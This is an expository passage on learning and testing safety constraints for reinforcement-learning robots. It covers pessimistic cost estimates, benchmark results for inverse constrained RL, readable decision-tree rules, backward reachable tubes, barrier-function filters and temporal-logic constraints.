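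Pessimism matters more for costs than for rewards. An agent can choose well with inaccurate reward estimates if they rank the actions correctly, but it has to compare its estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost is 25.5 and the estimate is 24.5, a Lagrangian method lowers the multiplier when it should raise it.

### What the caution costs in reward

Every policy that meets the limit under a valid upper bound also meets it under the true cost, but the reverse isn't true, so the robot may have to give up a good policy just because its cost is uncertain. If the networks' disagreement adds only 0.04 to the estimated cost of each step, the margin uses up 4 of a limit of 25 at γ = 0.99. With a limit of 0, any margin that is positive everywhere leaves no feasible policy.

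Wu and colleagues reduce this loss by making the policy settle down. Their full method, CAL, adjusts the Lagrange multiplier ν temporarily at each policy update:

ν̃ = max( 0, ν − w · ( d − pessimistic cost ) )

The weight w is fixed. If ν is 2, w is 0.5 and the limit is 25, a pessimistic cost of 27 raises the effective multiplier to 3, and a cost of 23 lowers it to 1. The policy returns quickly when it exceeds the limit and doesn't become needlessly cautious when it is below. Training therefore spends more time near one good policy and collects data there. The networks' predictions for those states start to converge, the margin shrinks and the robot can use more of its limit.

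In the two example tasks, with six random seeds each, this reduced the swings in reward and cost compared with using the ensemble alone. CAL needed a k of only 0.5. Across the benchmark tasks, it matched the final performance of leading methods that learn only from the current policy's runs, with far fewer samples and fewer violations during training. A robot can therefore be cautious without losing much reward in the end, provided it can collect enough data about the policies it might use.

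Collecting the data can itself be dangerous. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) addresses this with a backup policy that is known to be safe. Its method, SOOPER, adds the cost of the run so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost the backup policy would still incur. If the total would exceed the limit, the backup policy takes over. For example, with a limit of 25, a robot that has incurred a cost of 18 can keep exploring if the pessimistic estimate is 6. If its next action would raise the total to 26, the backup policy takes over before the robot takes that action.

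The pessimistic estimate in SOOPER falls as the robot learns how the world responds, so the robot can gradually explore more. SOOPER's safety guarantee applies during training, and ICRL lacks a guarantee of this kind. But SOOPER assumes that the robot observes the true cost of each step, and that its uncertainty is about the effects of its actions. To use SOOPER with a learned cost function, designers would also need an upper bound on that function and a backup policy that is safe under the true cost.

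Pessimistic estimates are becoming more common in other kinds of training too. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) discusses MICE, a method that stores unsafe states and adds cost around them, but describes exploration within a cost limit as an open problem. For learned rewards in language models, developers usually take the lowest score in an ensemble or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. With a cost model, they would take the highest score or add the multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* instead proposes predicting a distribution of rewards for each response and deriving the size of the correction from it.

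*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* trains the reward model to give low scores to responses that a policy has selected for their high scores. Kim and colleagues' game applies the same idea to costs.

An ensemble reveals only the errors on which its networks disagree. If a wall hid part of the work area from the camera, the guides labelled every crossing there as safe, and all the networks learned the same mistake. They all predict a cost of 0, so the pessimistic cost is also 0, and the robot is free to spend a fifth of its time there. Increasing k doesn't help, because k multiplies a standard deviation of zero. The designers can discover such an error only by checking the trained robot's behaviour against information other than its training labels.

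## Testing a learned constraint before an agent relies on it

To check a trained robot against outside information, the designers need test cases where somebody knows whether and how badly it broke the true constraint. Researchers usually get these by writing a rule into a simulator, hiding it from the learning algorithm and using it only to score the result. When nobody can write the rule down, people have to judge the test runs, and the designers have to keep those judgements out of the training data.

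### Four checks

1. **Held-out runs.** Train a policy under the learned constraint and run it from new starting points on the demonstrated task. Count the runs with a true violation and record the reward. This reveals dangers that the constraint misses and the reward leads to.
2. **Known cases.** Apply the constraint to places or trips that people already know to be safe or unsafe. This reveals errors in places the trained policy never visits.
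3. **A new reward.** Change the task and retrain. This reveals errors that did no harm under the old reward, such as a needless ban on the third route.
4. **A new robot or environment.** Change how the robot moves, or where it works, and retrain. This reveals whether the constraint describes the harm itself or only what the demonstrator's robot had to do to avoid it.

The designers should also record whether each test run broke the learned constraint, which helps explain any violation of the true one. If the robot broke both, the training algorithm failed to enforce the learned constraint. If it broke only the true constraint, the learned one is wrong, and training the policy better won't help.

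If a test finds no violations in 100 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. The held-out test in HC-RLHF provides the same kind of assurance for an average cost.

### What too loose and too strict look like

Suppose the true rule forbids the whole work area, and the designers have learned three constraints from the guides' usual deliveries. One matches the rule. A loose one forbids only the south half of the work area. A strict one forbids the whole work area and the third route.

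The designers know 20 unsafe places, half of them in the north of the work area, and 20 safe places, five of them along the third route. They also have two new customers, Anna and Ben. For Anna, who lives beside the third route, that route is worth 10 and the long route is worth 6. For Ben, a route through the north half is worth 10 and the long route is worth 7. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is the share of runs with a violation and the second is the reward collected before any violation.

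| Check | Exact | Too loose | Too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deliveries | 0% / 9 | 0% / 9 | 0% / 9 |
| Unsafe places it forbids, out of 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Safe places it forbids, out of 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Deliveries to Anna | 0% / 10 | 0% / 10 | 0% / 6 |
| Deliveries to Ben | 0% / 7 | 100% / 0 | 0% / 7 |

On the usual deliveries, all three constraints appear correct. The short route crosses both halves of the work area, so even the loose constraint rules it out, and the robot has no reason to take the third route anyway. With the loose constraint, the robot commits violations once a reward leads it through the gap. The strict constraint never causes a violation, so designers who look only at violations would rate it as highly as the exact one.

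Counting reward only up to the first violation also matters because a plain total would make the loose constraint look best. Under that constraint, the robot earns 10 by driving through the north half to Ben, more than it earns under either of the other constraints.

The Safe RLHF cost model was too strict. When Pandit and colleagues tested it on known cases, it flagged nearly every safe response.

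### The first common benchmark

Early work on ICRL had no shared tests. Researchers picked their own environments, added a rule and generated their own demonstrations. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a common set with three kinds of environment:

- five simulated robots, each with a boundary it must not cross
- a motorway simulator made from 3,041 recorded traffic scenes in Germany, with either a speed limit of 40 m/s or a minimum gap of 20 m to other cars
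- 7-by-7 grids with four different layouts of forbidden cells

The researchers trained agents on the true rule with PPO-Lagrangian and used them to generate the demonstrations. They could not use the human drivers as experts because nobody knows exactly which constraints those drivers obeyed.

The researchers compared four methods. MECL is Anwar and colleagues' approach, BC2L uses an ordinary classifier as the constraint, and GACL adds a learned penalty to the reward. VICRL, which they introduced in the same paper, learns a distribution over constraints. Each entry gives the share of runs with a violation, then the reward collected before any violation.

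| Environment | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 0% / 3,480 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| Biased Pendulum | 100% / 0.9 | 58% / 5.7 | 73% / 1.0 | 39% / 6.6 |
| Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 141 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Motorway, speed | 14% / −19.3 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
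| Motorway, gap | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

VICRL did best overall, but no method was best everywhere, and violation rates of 24% or more on the motorway are far from safe. GACL had the fewest violations there and by far the lowest reward, partly because its car left the road much more often than the others and was no longer speeding once it had.

On the grids, most of the methods produced policies that closely matched the expert's, but the constraints they recovered differed considerably from the true ones and usually forbade too many cells. A method can therefore do well on held-out runs and still fail on known cases. MECL and VICRL both include terms meant to keep the constraint small, but these had little effect.

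Liu and colleagues also made the tests harder. Performance fell as more of the demonstrations contained violations, and MECL, the most robust method, did much worse when 80% contained them. Moderate random noise in the robots' movements did little harm, and some noise reduced violations for MECL and BC2L by making their constraints stricter. When the motorway demonstrations obeyed both rules, violations stayed about the same but rewards fell considerably.

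The motorway rules are less realistic than they sound. The researchers tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, but in many scenes the car started above the limit, so every run in those scenes counted as a violation. They also tried gaps of 40 and 60 m, but even an agent that knew the rule kept driving off the road to keep its distance. The 20 m gap they settled on gives a driver two thirds of a second at 30 m/s, while the usual advice is two seconds. A method that passes this test can recover a rule from demonstrations, but the car may still drive unsafely.

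Later work has kept much of this design. Hugessen and colleagues used the same types of robot and the same two measures, and the CA-ICRL paper added the motorway. The 2024 survey by Liu and colleagues still covers discrete, virtual and realistic test environments. Papadopoulos and Vouros moved to Safety-Gymnasium with human demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues scored how well the learned unsafe area overlaps the true one, which checks the constraint on known cases. The 2022 benchmark does not test a constraint with a new reward or a new robot, so researchers have had to devise their own transfer tests.

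### Constraints that people can read

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) ran one of the more informative transfer tests in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. Their method has the unusual advantage of producing a list of written rules instead of a neural network.

The method describes each step of the demonstrations by a few features, such as speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. A decision tree finds the ranges of each feature where the expert's data cluster. These ranges form boxes, and the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is outside all of them. The method learns these boxes without the expert's reward or a simulator.

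In a small example, an agent crosses a square room from one corner to the opposite one, and the expert's steps fill two boxes that form an L. The method turns the area outside the L into six rules, then trains an agent and counts how often the agent breaks each one. It drops the rules that the agent rarely breaks, since they probably cover places with little reward. The one remaining rule forbids the agent from being more than 0.3 of the way up the room while it is between 0.1 and 0.7 of the way across.

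Dropping rules makes the list easier to read and removes bans that have not been tested with any reward. But an agent with a different goal may run into a real danger that one of the dropped rules covered. Designers who plan to reuse a constraint should keep the full list and have someone review it.

The paper bases its safety argument on the convex hull of Lindner and colleagues, and wrongly states that a union of boxes is convex. In the example, the points (0.1, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.9) both lie in the L, but their midpoint, (0.4, 0.6), lies in the forbidden area. The hull's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to these rules, and the evidence for them has to come from tests.

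Baert and colleagues used two simulated robots, Point and Car, and two tasks among hazards: reaching a goal and pushing a box to a goal. They learned rules from each combination of robot and task, then trained agents under those rules on every combination. The table gives reward followed by true cost for Point, averaged over ten trials.

| Rules learned from | Point reaching a goal | Point pushing a box |
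|---|---|---|
| Point reaching a goal | 13.9 / 27.9 | 0.6 / 54.5 |
| Car reaching a goal | 12.2 / 41.0 | 0.9 / 50.3 |
| Point pushing a box | 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.6 / 26.2 |
| Car pushing a box | 0.1 / 13.9 | 0.5 / 25.7 |

Rules learned from reaching a goal were too loose for pushing a box and roughly doubled the true cost. Rules learned from pushing were too strict for reaching a goal, cutting the cost from 27.9 to 4.5 but also the reward from 13.9 to 0.5, so the robot hardly did its task. The demonstrations partly explain this, since even agents trained on the true constraint were bad at pushing, and the method can only copy such experts.

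Changing the robot did less harm than changing the task, but results still got worse. Point's cost rose by almost half under Car's constraints. Under Point's constraints, Car's reward fell from 15.1 to 4.9, while its cost stayed about the same. These results fall short of the claim in the paper's introduction that constraints, once learned, could be "seamlessly applied to other agents undertaking diverse tasks".

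Readable rules help most where there is no true constraint to test against. Baert and colleagues also learned rules from the German motorway recordings. Agents trained under these rules had fewer collisions and left the road less often than agents with a hand-designed reward, but reading the rules reveals two problems.

One rule sets a minimum speed of 20.67 m/s, so a car that slows to 15 m/s behind a traffic jam breaks it. Another makes a car in the right-hand lane move left when the lane beside it has enough space ahead and behind, which is the opposite of the usual rule to keep right. The researchers call this second rule debatable. A neural network could have learned both rules without anyone noticing.

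The advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. For the Point robot, which senses hazards in 16 directions, the shortened list still had more than a dozen rules, some combining four sensor readings. Deeper trees give more detailed and stricter rules, and the designers have to find the best depth for each environment.

### Why weak brakes change the constraint

Point and Car have different wheels, but they operate in the same kind of environment and both stop quickly. A robot that takes longer to stop or turn raises a more fundamental problem, because a careful driver also avoids situations in which it would be too late to prevent a collision.

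Suppose a car drives towards a wall. At speed v, with brakes that slow it by a metres per second every second, it needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. At 10 m/s this is 10 m if a is 5, and 20 m if a is 2.5. The true rule is the same for both cars, namely not to hit the wall. But a careful driver with strong brakes is never less than 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and one with weak brakes is never less than 20 m from it. An algorithm that learns from where drivers don't go will learn a different constraint from each.

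Control engineers call the states in which failure has already happened the *failure set*. The *backward reachable tube* also includes every state from which failure is unavoidable. The tube contains every combination of distance and speed v where the distance is below v²/10 for the strong brakes, or v²/5 for the weak brakes.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves that safe demonstrations can't distinguish the failure set from the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. Any policy that never fails, including the expert's, must stay out of the tube. Forbidding the whole tube therefore rules out no safe policy, and the best policies are the same whether the constraint forbids the tube or only the failure set.

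The paper's main theorem shows that ICRL recovers the tube exactly under ideal conditions. The expert and the unconstrained learner must both behave randomly enough to occasionally visit every state open to them. A classifier then compares how often each visits a state and assigns an infinite cost to the states that only the learner visits, which are the states in the tube.

In practice, experts don't visit every safe state, so an algorithm may also forbid safe states outside the tube. Demonstrations of several tasks reduce this excess.

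### Experiments with an agile and a sluggish car

The researchers tested this on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle while a disturbance, such as wind, pushed it about. One version, the agile car, could reverse fast enough to back away from the obstacle against the strongest push. The sluggish version could barely reverse, so once it was close to the obstacle and facing it, the disturbance could force a collision.

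For each version, they trained experts on about 200 pairs of start and goal positions and inferred a constraint with Kim and colleagues' game. They also calculated the true tubes with a standard numerical method. The learned constraints looked similar to these tubes, and the constraint for the sluggish car was clearly larger. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space the experts rarely visited.

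The result also explains why researchers seldom noticed the difference in earlier work. Most ICRL experiments use simulated robots that can stop or turn almost at once, so the tube and the failure set are nearly the same.

### Which transfers are safe

A constraint learned from a car with weak brakes is too strict for a car with strong brakes. At 10 m from the wall, the strong car could safely drive at 10 m/s, but the constraint allows only about 7 m/s. This shows up as lost reward with no violations.

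Transferring a constraint from a car with strong brakes to one with weak brakes may be safe, even though the constraint allows states from which the weak car can't stop in time. Suppose the weak car is 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s. The constraint allows this because it only requires more than 10 m at that speed. If the car then brakes as hard as it can, it enters the forbidden region 5 m from the wall, still doing 7 m/s. Training with a limit of 0 violations over whole runs counts that entry as a violation, so the policy learns to start braking at 20 m.

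The paper reaches the same conclusion for a constraint learned from an extremely agile robot, whose tube equals the failure set. It also concludes that a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot is over-conservative for a sluggish one, but this doesn't follow. A robot outside its own tube can stay outside it indefinitely. The paper assumes that the more agile robot's tube lies entirely inside the sluggish one's, so a sluggish robot that avoids its own tube also avoids the smaller one. The weak car that starts braking at 20 m always keeps a distance of at least v²/5, so a ban on distances below v²/10 doesn't restrict it.

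All of this assumes a perfectly learned constraint and a policy that never breaks it. The researchers derived the effects of transfer by comparing sets and did not train policies to confirm them, so designers still need the fourth check. That check should include the least controllable version of the robot they expect to use, such as one carrying a full load on a wet road.

Besides combining constraints from several robots, designers can make a constraint less specific to one robot by giving the network only features that don't depend on how a robot moves, as Anwar and colleagues did with position. A constraint on position alone can't include a braking distance, but it also can't express a rule about speed.

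Choosing which robots to learn from can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) do this for rewards in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn, then picks the dynamics that should most reduce uncertainty about the reward. Their guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, and the amount of data it requires doesn't grow with the number of dynamics available. Their result doesn't cover constraints, but the same approach could help separate a failure set from the tubes around it.

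### Turning the learned set into a safety filter

The tube is more useful than the failure set for some purposes. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the tube to build a filter that corrects a robot's actions while the robot is running.

A control barrier function B is positive in states where the robot can stay safe and negative elsewhere. A safety filter takes the ordinary controller's action and changes it as little as possible to keep B from falling too fast. In a common version, B's rate of change must be at least −αB for some positive α, so the limit tightens as B approaches zero.

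For the car with strong brakes, B can be the distance to the wall minus v²/10. With α = 1, a car at 10 m/s may hold its speed until it is 20 m from the wall. At the same speed, the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more when it is 15 m away, and at the full 5 m/s² when it is 10 m away.

With the weak car, this filter would cause a crash, because at 20 m the car needs full braking at once and the filter doesn't yet require any. Constrained training can compensate for a constraint from another robot because it accounts for the rest of the run. A filter uses only the present state and the rate of change, so the set it is based on has to match the robot.

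Engineers usually train a barrier function on simulated states that someone has labelled safe or unsafe. The method instead takes these labels from a constraint learned with a version of Kim and colleagues' game. The table compares the resulting barrier function with one trained on true labels.

| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, true labels |
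|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked almost as well on the simpler systems but led to more than ten times as many collisions on the drone. Two earlier methods that also learn barrier functions from demonstrations did far worse there, with collision rates of 66% and 75%. Part of the drone's problem came from the shortcut of training the barrier function only in the last round. Retraining it in every round lowered collisions to 9.3% and took about a quarter longer.

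The results also depended heavily on the score above which a state counts as unsafe. The researchers used values from 0.3 to 0.6, depending on the task, and suggest choosing the value on validation data. Designers need known cases to do that, so the second check is part of both building and testing the filter.

### Rules about the order of events

Some rules can't be written as a cost on single states and actions. Suppose a robot may enter a loading bay only after a guard has waved it in. If the state doesn't record the wave, entering has the same cost before and after it, so the cost is wrong in one of the two cases.

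*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns these rules as formulas in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates pieces of formulas to find one that every demonstration satisfies and that as many runs as possible from earlier policies break. The method then trains a new policy under that formula and repeats the process, as in Kim and colleagues' game. To make the rule usable in a CMDP, the method adds to the state a record of which required events have happened.

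The researchers tested four rules in simulation. One required an agent to avoid red regions always and blue ones until it had reached green, and another required it to visit red, green and blue in that order. The other two specified the contact a robot had to keep while wiping a surface or inserting a peg into a shallow hole. They tested transfer on wavy surfaces, larger maps with new regions, and holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10.

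In the new environments, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. All the other methods, including those of Anwar, Jang and Kim and their colleagues, broke the rules in more than 85.9% of runs, apart from one that often got stuck at the start of the wiping task. This is expected of methods that can't represent order, so it is little evidence of how they handle rules they can express.

Even with ILCL, the agent broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs with the peg. Cho and colleagues note that one bad moment makes a whole run count as a violation, and that their Lagrangian training tends to accept some violations in exchange for reward. They also scored peg runs that obeyed the learned formula, and only 11.2% of these broke the true rule. Most of the failures therefore probably came from training, not from the formula, but designers could not have told this from the 63.3% alone.

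The learned formulas were close to the true ones, but small errors can still matter. In the task with three regions to visit in order, the learned distances for red and blue were 0.001 too large, and 18.5% of the runs that obeyed the learned formula broke the true rule. An agent that stops as soon as the learned formula allows may end up just short of a region.

The researchers also tested the peg rule, learned entirely in simulation, on a real robot arm. After four hours of practice on each hole, the arm inserted the peg at tilts of 90, 60 and −25 degrees while keeping the contact the rule requires. This shows that the transfer can work, but three holes are too few to estimate how often it fails.
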